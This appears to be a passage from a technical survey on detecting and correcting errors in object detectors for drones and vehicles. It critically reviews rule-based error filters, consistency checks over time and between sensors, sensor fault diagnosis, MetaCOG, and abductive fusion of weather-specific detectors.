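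The claim about contradictions is too strong. If two labels contradict each other, at least one is wrong in any weather, but the rule may discard the correct one. Suppose a model gives each image a broad label and a specific one, and it labels 100 images "tank", 90 of them correctly. For the 10 it gets wrong, it also chooses a type of tank as the specific label, so the two labels agree. For 20 of the real tanks, snow leads it to choose a type of truck, so the labels contradict each other even though "tank" is correct. A rule that discards "tank" whenever the labels contradict each other would remove those 20 correct labels and lower the precision of "tank" from 0.90 to 0.875 (70 of 80).

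An error rule based on the sensor's configuration can also fail in a new environment. A camera setting that causes most of the errors in summer may hardly matter in a blizzard, when the model is wrong on most images whatever the setting.

Shakarian and colleagues also make a more modest suggestion that is easier to defend. A developer can measure a cue's error rate (the share of the boxes it flags that are wrong) on several samples, and expect the cue to help until the model's overall error rate comes close to that value. The margin is wide if the cue's error rate is 90% and very small if it is 65%. But the margin is only useful if the cue's error rate holds up in the new environment, which a developer can't check without labels from that environment. Labelling about 40 flagged boxes would probably reveal a fall from 90% to 65%. Establishing that the cue had become harmful would take many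 hundreds of labelled boxes, because the error rate among unflagged boxes would be 71%, only slightly higher than 65%.

### Why relabelling is harder

Suppose a cue flags 20 predictions of "vehicle", and the objects are eight vehicles, five trees, four construction sites and three pedestrians. The error rate among these predictions is 0.6, above the overall error rate of 0.4, so discarding them raises precision. But "vehicle" is still the best single guess. Relabelling all 20 as "nature" would reduce the number of correct labels from eight to five.

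Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling can't raise the precision of a class if the relabelled predictions are right no more often than the model's own predictions of that class. If the detector had reported "nature" 100 times and been right 70 times, adding the 20 relabelled boxes, of which 5 are right, would lower its precision from 0.70 to 75 ÷ 120 = 0.625. This limit is likely to apply to a well-trained model because it has already chosen the most probable class. Raising precision then requires information that distinguishes among the flagged objects.

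When a task has only two classes, rejecting one label leaves only the other. In the keynote talk *Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) says that correction improved F1 much more in two-class tasks than in tasks with several classes.

The limit applies to the precision of the new class. Relabelling can still increase that class's recall, and can increase overall accuracy when the new label is right more often than the one it replaces.

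### Results on GPS tracks

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on models that classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. They never split segments of the same journey between the training and test sets, as earlier studies often had. They learned the rules from the same data used to train the models, with the speed limit and the yes-or-no classifiers as cues.

| Model | Alarm precision | Catch rate | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with detection and correction |
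|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.996 | 0.780 | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| The same with an attention layer | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.751 | 0.763 |

The detection scores are much higher than those of any image monitor described so far, and they are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. The convolutional network mislabels 24.5% of the tracks, and its rules catch nearly all of these errors. Replacing each flagged label with a random choice among the other four classes would correct a quarter of the caught errors and raise accuracy to about 0.81, but the learned correction rules left it at 0.755.

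Part of the reason may be that the correction algorithm is conservative. It considers a relabelling only if the new label is right more often than the model's own predictions of that class. This protects precision but rules out many changes that would improve accuracy. The detection scores and the accuracies may also come from different data. Until someone resolves this, the GPS detection scores are weak evidence of what rules can do for images.

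Xi and colleagues also removed walking and driving from the training data but kept them in the test data. Without any examples of the new classes, the rules improved accuracy by 6% to 9%, depending on the model. The rules could not assign either missing class, and they attribute the gain to error detection. When they gave the rule learner 20% of the samples from the unseen classes, accuracy reached 0.65 for all three models, an improvement of 17% to 18%. The models did not change, so this could be a way to adapt to a new place without retraining them when a few labels are available.

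On test data that resembled the training data, recall never fell by more than ε, and often fell by much less. Xi and colleagues suggest that developers could choose a different ε for each class. A drone operator might allow a large loss of recall for trees and almost none for pedestrians.

### Results on images with two levels of labels

Kricheli and colleagues worked with classifiers that give each image a specific label and a broad one, such as "T-14" and "tank". They used a new collection of 9,444 photographs of military vehicles, along with 50 classes from ImageNet and 36 from OpenImages. The cues for a specific label included the model's broad labels, and the cues for a broad label included its specific labels. The cues also included the outputs of weaker models and yes-or-no classifiers trained on the same data.

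The table shows the alarm F1 for three monitors. The last column is the lowest score a monitor could get by flagging every image, calculated from the classifiers' accuracy on specific labels.

| Images | Neural error predictor | DetRuleLearn | F1-optimising rules | Flagging everything, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
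| OpenImages, 36 classes | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The ImageNet result is the most impressive because the rules found most of the classifier's errors even though it made few. On OpenImages, the F1-optimising rules scored only slightly higher than a monitor that flags everything might, and DetRuleLearn scored lower. The rules had an advantage in the comparison with the neural error predictor because they could use the outputs of several extra models and the predictor could not.

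The learned rules also recovered relationships between labels that the algorithm had not been given. If the rule for "T-14" lists every broad label except "tank" as a sign of error, a T-14 must be a tank. Kricheli and colleagues found that the method recovered most of the constraints in the true hierarchy. When they replaced the labels of some specific classes with labels of other classes, recovery declined gradually.

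They then retrained the classifiers with an extra penalty for violating the recovered constraints. Accuracy on specific labels rose from 54.4% to 62.4% for military vehicles, from 57.7% to 60.1% on OpenImages and from 85.8% to 86.3% on ImageNet. Contradictory pairs of labels also became rarer. Using the rules in training improves the model before deployment and avoids the loss of recall that comes with discarding predictions.

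However, contradictions account for only a small part of the monitor's success. The vehicle classifier contradicted itself on 7.8% of the test images but got the specific label wrong on 45.6% of them, so a monitor that flagged only contradictions would catch at most 17% of the images with an error. An alarm F1 of 0.83 requires a catch rate of at least 71%, so the monitor must have caught most of these errors using the other models' outputs. Contradictions are the cues most likely to work everywhere, but they catch the fewest errors. Agreement between models trained on the same photographs is much more likely to change in a new place.

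### Results on the mixed-weather drone images

Ngu and colleagues ran DetRuleLearn on their six weather detectors with ε = 0.5, learning the rules from each detector's own training images. The rules made no difference to the detectors trained on maple leaves, rain and fog. For the other three, the scores before and after were:

| Detector trained on | Mixed set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
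| No weather | 1 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.36 |
| No weather | 2 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| No weather | 3 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Snow | 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| Snow | 2 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Snow | 3 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| Dust | 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
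| Dust | 2 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Dust | 3 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.52 → 0.50 |

If the scores pool all four classes, the no-weather detector reported about 10,900 boxes on the second set, and the rules discarded about 7,900 of them, roughly 98% of which were wrong. Before the rules were applied, 84% of the detector's boxes were wrong, so a cue would have reduced precision if less than 84% of the boxes it flagged were wrong.

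Even so, its F1 of 0.21 after filtering was well below the 0.31 that the fog detector, the weakest of the other five, reached without rules. Training the detector on some form of bad weather improved F1 more than the best set of rules did.

The rules did more harm than good for the snow and dust detectors. On the first set, about 45% of the boxes they discarded from the snow detector's output were correct. The other 55% or so were errors, compared with 41% of all the detector's boxes, so precision rose slightly, but recall fell enough to lower F1.

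Ngu and colleagues point out that recall fell by much less than the 0.5 that the budget allowed. But ε is only an upper limit, and it applies to the images from which the rules were learned. In a new environment, a cue may hold for many more correct predictions, so recall could fall by more than ε. Leiva and colleagues later varied ε on the first mixed set and found that, as expected, precision rose and recall fell as ε increased.

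Precision did not fall in any of the 18 combinations of detector and test set. This is the best evidence so far that some cues keep working under distribution shift. But all the test sets show the same simulated city, so a cue based on the usual size of a car could not fail there the way it might in a town with many motorcycles.

### Who writes the cues

Leiva and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written cues don't transfer to new places. One earlier cue checks whether the centre of a pedestrian's box lies on a street, which requires a map of the streets in the new scene. Another compares a box's area with the average for its class in training. The cues are also the same for every detector, so they can't capture one detector's tendency to confuse snow-covered cars with bushes. Leiva and colleagues replaced them with a single learned cue, which holds when the label-vector-pool forest's error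 probability passes a threshold. The rule learner picks the threshold for each detector and class, and a larger ε lowers it and produces more alarms.

To compare the two kinds of cue, they fused the six detectors' outputs after filtering and measured the final F1. Scores with hand-written and learned cues differed by at most 0.0018. They conclude that the learned cue does not reduce accuracy. But the comparison is not sensitive enough to show that either kind of cue is useful, because a simple vote among the six detectors, with no rules, did about as well. The simulated city was also fixed, so the experiment did not test the hand-written cues on the problem that motivated replacing them.

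Both approaches still require judgement about the new environment. An engineer who writes cues by hand has to decide which expectations will still hold there, and for the learned cue, someone has to decide which training conditions are similar enough to it.

### What readable rules are worth

Engineers can edit a readable rule before deployment without any labelled data, which is its main practical advantage. Suppose a rule for the drone's detector treats a "nature" box as an error if it isn't green. An engineer who knows the drone will fly over snow or desert can see that this condition will flag real trees and bushes, and can delete it. A random forest that had learned the same association would need new training examples to correct it, and its developer might not notice the problem until after the flight.

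Readable cues can also help determine the fallback. If a vehicle's box overlaps a pedestrian's, the drone should probably keep its distance, since a person may be there whichever box is right. If a box has an implausible size, checking the altitude reading may be enough.

This advantage depends on what the cues are. An engineer can easily assess "the box overlaps a pedestrian's box", but can judge "the forest's error probability is at least 0.6" only as a number. Many of the cues that Kricheli and colleagues used are outputs of other neural networks, so their rules show which network disagreed but not why. The easiest rules to read may also be the weakest. Contradictions between labels are clear, but they could account for at most 17% of the errors on military vehicles.

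None of these experiments tested whether people make better decisions when they can read the rules. Xi and colleagues list human validation of the rules as future work in the 2025 version of their paper. In a useful test, engineers would read a description of a new environment and delete the cues they expect to fail there, and researchers would then measure whether the edited rules outperform the originals.

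## Checking outputs for consistency over time and between sensors

The rules in the previous section came from labelled examples of a model's errors, but developers can also write checks without labels, using facts that hold in any place or weather. A parked car can't vanish for a tenth of a second and then return, and a lidar should also detect a truck that a camera detects 20 metres ahead. If a model's outputs conflict with such a fact, at least one output is wrong.

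### Hand-written assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned this idea into a programming tool. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means that it found no problem. They wrote four for vehicle detectors:

- Flicker: a vehicle disappears and returns within a set time.
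- Appear: a vehicle appears and disappears again within a set time.
- Multibox: three boxes overlap heavily.
- Agree: a box from the lidar detector, projected onto the camera image, overlaps no box from the camera detector.

They ran the first three on video of a street at night, a new environment for the detector, which had learned from still photographs. They then checked 50 random alarms from each assertion by hand. The model had made an error in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the appear alarms and all of the multibox alarms. The figure was 98% for the agree assertion, which they tested on driving data. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code.

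The assertions also found errors that a confidence score would miss, including wrong boxes with higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes. Flicker can reveal a missed object, because the frames before and after show where the missing box belongs. Kang and colleagues used this to fill in missing boxes and retrain the detector without human labels, which raised its mean average precision on the night video from 34.4% to 49.9%.

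These results measure the precision of the alarms but not the share of errors they caught, because nobody counted the errors that set off no assertion. The flicker check also needs frequent images. Kang and colleagues could not use it on their driving data, which had only two frames per second, so a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel ten metres between frames.

### Formulas about time and space

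Some developers write their checks in a formal logic, so that one program can evaluate any of them. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) has symbols for objects, classes, confidence scores and the order of frames. An extension, Spatio-temporal Quality Logic, adds the areas and positions of boxes. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a program that evaluates such formulas while a vehicle drives. One of their formulas requires every confident detection to have existed in the previous frame:

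for every object *a* in the current frame: (P(a) > 0.8 ∧ *a* is away from the image edges) ⇒ in the previous frame there was an object *b* with b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7.

P is the confidence score, ⇒ means "if … then", and b = a means that a tracking program gave both boxes the same identity number. The condition about the edges excludes objects that are just entering the picture. Suppose a pedestrian stands in the middle of the image for five frames, and the detector misses her in the third:

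| Frame | Confidence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | No earlier frame to compare | Not evaluated |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 > 0.8, and 0.85 > 0.7 in frame 1 | Holds |
| 3 | No box | No object to check | Holds |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 > 0.8, but no box in frame 3 | Violated |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.91 > 0.8, and 0.88 > 0.7 in frame 4 | Holds |

The alarm comes one frame after the miss, when the pedestrian reappears. If the detector had also missed her in frames 4 and 5, the formula would have held throughout. The formula can also raise a false alarm. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector immediately reports him with a confidence of 0.9, the detection violates the formula even though it is correct.

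A formula can look correct but check almost nothing, so developers should run each one on examples of the error it is meant to catch. Balakrishnan and colleagues meant their second formula to require that each box overlap the same object's previous box by at least 30%. As printed, it requires that, for each object *a*, the previous frame contain some object *b* such that, *if* *b* = *a*, the boxes overlap by that much. Any object other than *a* makes the "if" part false and the whole condition true, so the formula passes whenever a second object is in view. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix it. Their experiments measured only computing time, about 0.6 milliseconds per frame with ten objects, so they don't show how many errors either formula catches.

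Later work has extended what the formulas can describe. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduced a logic that treats objects as regions of space, whereas TQTL works with two-dimensional detections. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies formulas directly to a network's learned features, because the extra models that turn images into labels are often slow and brittle. In tests on robot manipulation, the results closely matched what had happened. But a formula about features is reliable in a new environment only if the features keep their meaning there.

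### Finding the faulty sensor

When a camera and a lidar disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The plan-based risk alarm described earlier assumed that another program had already worked this out. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents such a program, built around a diagnostic graph that links each possible fault to the tests it can affect. Any check can serve as a test, including a TQTL formula.

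Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and three tests compare them in pairs. The camera disagrees with the lidar and with the radar, while the lidar and radar agree. The simplest algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. A camera fault explains both failures, so the algorithm identifies the camera as faulty. The other explanation, that the lidar and radar are wrong in the same way, needs two faults. A probabilistic version learns from labelled data how often each test misses a fault or fails without one, then looks for the most probable set of faults.

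There is a limit to how many simultaneous faults such a system can identify. A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults uniquely when no more than κ are present. If each test compares two possible faults and may pass when both are present, then

κ ≤ (N − 1) ÷ 2,

where N is the number of possible faults. With one possible fault for each of three sensors, κ is at most 1. If the lidar and radar both fail in the same way, the results are identical to those of a camera fault, and the algorithm blames the only sensor that is right.

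Antonante and colleagues applied the method to Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Eighteen tests compared the number, position and class of the obstacles reported by its camera, lidar, radar and sensor-fusion modules. The number of faults that the method is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are:

| How each test behaves | Faults it can always identify |
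|---|---|
| It fails whenever any fault that it covers is present | 5 |
| It may pass if all the faults that it covers are present | 3 |
| It may pass if any fault that it covers is present | 0 |

The tests in the last row are the easiest to build, and the smallest-set algorithm assumed tests of this kind in the experiments. Apollo's tests can miss faults. One compares only the number of obstacles, so if the camera misses a car and the lidar misses a pedestrian, the counts match and the test passes.

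The experiments used ten simulated traffic scenarios, such as an overturned truck, in varied light and weather. The probabilistic version correctly judged whether each possible fault was present or absent 93.3% of the time. It found only 67% of the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. A much simpler rule, which always attributes the fault to the sensor that the designer trusts less, was 92.4% accurate. The training and test samples came from the same ten scenarios, so these figures may overstate performance in a new place.

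The simple approach, raising an alarm when any test failed, was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. Its accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic version, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A developer could therefore raise the alarm at the first failed test and use the probabilistic version to locate the fault.

Antonante and colleagues also simulated a deer crossing the road, a scenario not used in training. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the alarm sounded 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But the deer then left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres both the camera and the lidar missed it. Since they agreed, the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding a check over time, because an obstacle that has left the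 radar's view has probably not disappeared.

A robot can also use its own movements to tell possible faults apart. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault and uses the control commands to make these predictions easier to distinguish. For example, when a drone turns, its camera image should shift, so an image that stays still suggests a camera fault.

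### Inferring the scene and the error rates together

None of these checks estimates how often a detector misses objects of each class or reports objects that aren't there. *MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) estimates both rates without labels, while also inferring which objects are in the scene. Its key assumption is that objects stay still while a camera views them from several positions.

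The calculation is easiest to follow in MetaGen, a simpler forerunner without positions, which Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020) presented in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*. Each class has a miss rate M and a hallucination rate H, the probability that the detector reports an object of that class when none is there. In their example, a detector processes three views of the same scene and reports:

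1. a cone and a cylinder
2. a cone, a cylinder and a sphere
3. a cone.

Suppose M and H both start at 1/6, and each object is equally likely to be present or absent. The detector reported the sphere in one view out of three. The probability of that pattern is

- if the sphere is present: (1 − M) × M² = 5/216
- if the sphere is absent: H × (1 − H)² = 25/216.

The probability that the sphere is present is therefore 5 ÷ (5 + 25) = 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.83 for the cylinder and 0.99 for the cone. The most likely scene contains a cone and a cylinder, which means the detector falsely detected a sphere once and missed the cylinder once. So MetaGen raises its estimates of H for spheres and M for cylinders, and lowers its estimate of M for cones.

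After many scenes, these estimates can lead MetaGen to go against the majority of views. Suppose it has estimated that the detector misses spheres 60% of the time and invents them 2% of the time (H = 0.02). If the detector reports a sphere in one of three views, the likelihood is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 if the sphere is present and 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.019 if it is absent. The probability that it is present is therefore 0.88, even though the detector reported no sphere in two of the three views.

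MetaGen can learn such rates without labels because real objects and hallucinations produce different patterns of reports across views. Suppose a detector reports 60 spheres in 100 scenes of three views each. If the scenes contain no spheres and the detector invents one in 20% of views, about ten scenes will have two or more reports. If half the scenes contain a sphere and the detector finds it in 40% of views, the total is still 60, but about 18 scenes will have two or more reports. Repeated reports in the same scene therefore suggest a real object that the detector often misses.

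MetaCOG applies the same reasoning to positions in three dimensions. It looks for the error rates V and scenes W that best explain all the detections D:

P(V, W | D) ∝ P(D | W, V) × P(V) × P(W).

It keeps 100 weighted guesses about V and W and revises them after each scene. The known camera positions help, because a real object should lie where the lines of sight from different views meet.

### How well MetaCOG works

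Berke and colleagues tested MetaCOG on rendered rooms with up to three objects from five classes, using 20 images of each room. It learned from 50 rooms and was tested on 50 others. Accuracy here is the number of correctly placed reports divided by the number of all matched and unmatched reports and objects. The middle column shows a version that kept its initial error rates instead of learning them:

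| Detector | Detector alone | Fixed error rates | MetaCOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

MetaCOG's average gain over the detectors alone is about 14 percentage points. Learning the rates mattered for the first two detectors but not for DETR, whose true miss rates were close to the initial guess. DETR's own score is low partly because Berke and colleagues accepted its five most confident detections in every image, however low their confidence, although the rooms never had more than three objects. In a harder test with five kinds of room and up to six objects, MetaCOG raised Faster R-CNN's accuracy only from 0.57 to 0.60, which could be due to chance.

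A simplified version, without positions, reached a final accuracy of 93.8% on 40,000 simulated faulty detectors, against 91.2% with fixed error rates. The gain was largest, at 21.8 points, for detectors that were wrong about 42% of the time. In an earlier test with 35,000 simulated detectors, MetaGen reached 85.6%, and a majority vote over the views reached 80.3%. However, the simulated detectors made independent errors in each view, as the method assumes.

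DETR falsely detected an average of 0.79 umbrellas per image, but MetaCOG estimated the rate at 0.25. Berke and colleagues attribute this to DETR's poor overall performance. Another possible reason is that DETR repeatedly labeled the same part of the room as an umbrella across views, which MetaCOG would interpret as a real umbrella.

MetaCOG also assumes accurate camera positions and several views of a scene in which nothing moves. A drone circling a damaged building might meet these conditions, but a car in traffic would not.

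### Errors that pass every check

Consistency checks can't catch an error that is consistent over time and between sensors. Suppose fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar for as long as she is in range. No box flickers, every formula about detected objects holds, and both sensors' outputs show an empty road. If there is also a radar and it detects her, the smallest-set algorithm identifies the radar as faulty. MetaCOG would infer that no pedestrian is there and would not raise its estimate of the miss rate.

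The error could then enter the training data. Berke and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN using MetaCOG's inferences as labels, which raised its accuracy from 0.69 to 0.81. Doing the same with images from the fog would train the detector to report an empty road.

A shared cause of failure can make a consistency check look far better in testing than in use. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians, and 8% of all pedestrians appear in fog so thick that both sensors miss them. In clear weather, each sensor misses about 2%, independently of the other. In a clear-weather test, comparing the sensors would catch 98% of the camera's misses. Over all conditions, it would catch only about 20%, because most of the camera's misses happen in fog, where the lidar fails too.

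Adding a sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. Radar is a good choice in fog because it is less sensitive to weather and light. In a road test for *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a camera model labelled a poster as a truck, but a lidar model detected no vehicle there, and the monitor flagged the conflict. Lidar measures depth, so a flat picture is less likely to cause a false detection.

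Different sensors don't guarantee independent errors, because their models may have learned from similar data. If neither a camera model nor a lidar model was trained on horse-drawn carts, both might miss one on a clear day. Models that share one camera image, which the next section covers, are even more likely to fail together, because anything that spoils the image affects them all. According to *TRIM*, installing extra sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost in production vehicles. *TRIM* instead uses earlier frames from the same lidar, which is cheaper but provides no independent measurement.

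Physical models make it possible to check an output against the raw measurement instead of against another output. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, check the heading of a vehicle that a neural network has detected by radar. They use the predicted box to calculate where the echoes should lie, how many there should be and how strong they should be. They repeat this for headings up to 10° to either side and choose the one that best matches the real echoes. A network that makes the same heading error in every frame would pass a check for consistency over time, but comparing its output with the echoes could still reveal the error.

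On 1,192 test frames, the correction reduced the share with a heading error of 5° or more from 23.7% to 15.9%. But the physical model is not precise enough to flag small errors. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true heading, it still suggested a change of 3.35° on average. All the data came from one vehicle in an indoor hall with a stationary radar, so the results don't show how well the method works in traffic. The method also needs a predicted box to start from, so it can't find a vehicle that the network missed.

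A map can reveal some of those misses. If it shows a traffic light at a junction and the detector reports none, the monitor can raise an alarm even if the detector's output is consistent across frames and sensors. Road geometry can also prevent false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check planning rather than perception, by comparing a driving model's written reasoning with the path it plans. With the language model Opus 5.5 as the judge, F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.82 when the monitor described the path relative to the lane instead of as raw coordinates. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Many of the earlier ones had occurred because the monitor misclassified a bend in the road as a sideways manoeuvre. But maps don't show pedestrians or other cars, and after a flood or an earthquake the map may be wrong where the detector is right.

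## Combining several models by abduction

A monitor that only discards suspect boxes can't raise recall, as the error rules on the weather detectors showed, but adding a second detector can, because it may find objects the first one missed. More detectors also produce more contradictions, so the system needs a way to choose when one reports a vehicle and another reports a bush in the same place. Leiva and colleagues (AAAI 2026) treat this choice as abduction, which is choosing the set of assumptions that best explains the observations without contradicting what is known. A typical assumption is that the snow detector is reliable for vehicles.

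### Which detector to trust about which class

The method uses three predicates, which are statements that can be true or false:

- error(i, c, ω): an error rule has flagged model *i*'s label *c* for object ω.
- accept(i, c): the system trusts model *i* when it reports class *c*.
- assign(c, ω): the final output gives object ω the label *c*.

One logical rule connects them:

assign(c, ω) ← (f_i(ω) = c) ∧ accept(i, c) ∧ ¬error(i, c, ω),

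where ¬ means "not". An object gets a label if at least one trusted model reports that label and no error rule has flagged the report. A separate constraint forbids two classes for the same object. Each model's error rules come from its own training data, with the recall budget ε described earlier, so developers don't need to know in advance how the models behave together.

Once the detectors and error rules have run, only the accept statements remain open. Six models and four classes make 24 pairs, and therefore 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible sets of accepted pairs. The system looks for the set *H* that solves

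maximise Pred(H) subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ,

where Pred(H) is the number of labels assigned, Inc(H) is the rate of conflicts and δ is the conflict budget. Leiva and colleagues maximise the number of labels to keep recall high. They also argue that well-trained models are usually right, so an explanation that rejects many of their labels is a poor one.

### Three detectors and four objects

Suppose detectors trained on snow, fog and rain look at the same scene. The table shows each reported label and its confidence:

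| Object | Snow detector | Fog detector | Rain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car | vehicle, 0.90 | vehicle, 0.80 | nature, 0.95 |
| 2. Pedestrian | pedestrian, 0.85 | – | – |
| 3. Tree | vehicle, 0.90, flagged | nature, 0.85 | – |
| 4. Car | – | vehicle, 0.75 | – |

An error rule has already flagged the snow detector's label for the tree. If the system accepts every pair, it assigns five labels, including two conflicting labels for object 1. With δ = 0, it has to resolve that conflict. Rejecting "nature" from the rain detector removes one label. Rejecting "vehicle" from both the snow and fog detectors removes two, because only the fog detector found object 4. The system therefore rejects the rain detector's "nature" and labels all four objects correctly. The best single detector, trained on fog, labels three correctly.

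If δ is now 0.2 conflicts per assigned label, one conflict among five labels is within the budget, so the system accepts everything. A tie-break then gives object 1 the label with the highest confidence, "nature". With a larger budget, more decisions therefore depend on the confidence scores of separately trained detectors, and a label scored 0.95 by one detector may be less likely to be correct than a label scored 0.90 by another.

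The method can also go wrong with δ = 0, because it counts labels regardless of whether they are right. Suppose the rain detector also reports two trees that the others don't. Rejecting its "nature" label would now discard three labels, while rejecting the two "vehicle" pairs would still discard two. The system would therefore keep "nature", mislabel the first car and lose the second, even if the two tree detections were false.

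### An exact solution and a greedy one

To find the best set exactly, Leiva and colleagues use an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here they are all 0 or 1. A is 1 if an object gets a label, E is 1 if the system rejects a pair, X is 1 if it uses a particular model's report of a particular object, and K is 1 if two labels conflict. In the version that Leiva and colleagues printed in August 2026, the program maximises the sum of all A under these constraints:

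- X(i, c, ω) ≤ 1 − E(i, c), so a rejected pair contributes nothing.
- X(i, c, ω) ≤ A(c, ω) ≤ the sum of X(i, c, ω) over the models that reported *c*, so a label needs a report to support it.
- A(c, ω) + A(c′, ω) − 1 ≤ K(ω, c, c′), so two labels on one object count as a conflict.
- The sum of A(c, ω) over all classes is at least 1, so every object gets a label.
- The sum of all K ≤ δ × the sum of all A, which is the conflict budget.

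These constraints are looser than the logical rule. X has an upper limit but no lower limit, so the program may ignore one report from an accepted pair and use the others. With δ = 0, it can then resolve any conflict by dropping either label, with the same total either way. In the example, the total would be four labels whether the program labeled the first car "vehicle" or "nature".

The program as written in the earlier paper limits the raw number of conflicts to δ, so any δ below 1 allows none. But Leiva and colleagues report the highest scores with δ between 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests that the program they ran measured conflicts on a different scale.

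The greedy search is faster. It goes through the model and class pairs one at a time, tries several values of ε for each, and adds the filtered reports that increase coverage most without exceeding the budget. With six models, four classes and 11 values of ε, that takes 264 trials. Because the search never revisits a decision, the result depends on the order of the pairs. If it began with the rain detector in the example, it would accept "nature" for the first car. It would then reject both "vehicle" pairs because they conflict with that choice, and so miss the second car.

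### Six detectors on 15 weather sets

The first study used six DETR detectors, an early transformer design, with one detector for each training condition of the weather dataset. Leiva and colleagues ran every combination method 50 times on each of 15 mixed-weather test sets. The F1 scores included:

| Test images | Average detector | Best detector | Majority vote | Greedy search | Integer program |
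|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set 1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mixed set 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| One very strong effect | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| All effects together, hardest set | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mean of all 15 sets | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The integer program had the highest F1 on all 15 sets, though the greedy search tied with it on mixed set 1. Compared with the best single detector, its F1 was on average 13.6% higher (about 0.05 in absolute terms) and its accuracy 16.6% higher. Accuracy here is correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false detections and misses. The greedy search did worse than the best single detector on four sets.

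Relative gains look large when scores are low. On the hardest set, F1 rose by a sixth, from 0.18 to 0.21, but accuracy was still only 0.11. There were about eight errors, counting misses and false detections, for every correct detection, so a drone could not rely on the output with or without abduction.

The choice of settings probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be in practice. Leiva and colleagues tried 11 values each of δ and ε, up to 121 combinations, and found what they call "the chosen optimal δ values" by scoring the test sets, which requires labels that a new environment lacks. The comparison with the best single detector also relies on hindsight, since an operator wouldn't know which of the six would do best in the next storm, but picking the best of six benefits less from luck than picking the best of 121. On mixed set 1, a fairly wide range of settings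 gave the best scores (δ from 0.1 to 0.3 and ε from 0.1 to 0.5), so a developer who got the settings slightly wrong might lose little there. A fair test would choose both values on a few of the weather sets and apply them unchanged to the rest.

Removing the tie-break lowered the greedy search's F1 by 10% to 17%. It did not change the integer program's results, because the program's solutions already gave each object a single label.

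### Why voting looked so weak

Majority voting did worse than the average single detector on all 15 sets, which is surprising for such a common method. An error in the table may partly explain this. Accuracy as defined above equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so it cannot exceed F1. The other methods' scores fit this formula, but on mixed set 1 voting has an F1 of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.34. If the accuracy is right, the F1 should be 0.51. On mixed set 2, voting and the integer program have the same accuracy, 0.22.

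Calculating F1 from the reported accuracies raises voting's average from 0.20 to about 0.30, which is still below the average detector's 0.35. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the vote handled objects that most detectors missed. Leiva and colleagues describe the method as picking the most common class prediction, but that doesn't specify what happens when most detectors report nothing. If no detection counts as a vote, an object that only two of six detectors find is lost. Suppose each detector finds a quarter of the objects, as most of them did on mixed set 2, and their misses are independent. At least one detector would find 82% of the objects, but four or more would find only 4%. In practice, detectors miss the same objects more often than this assumes, but a rule that requires a majority will still lose many objects in bad weather.

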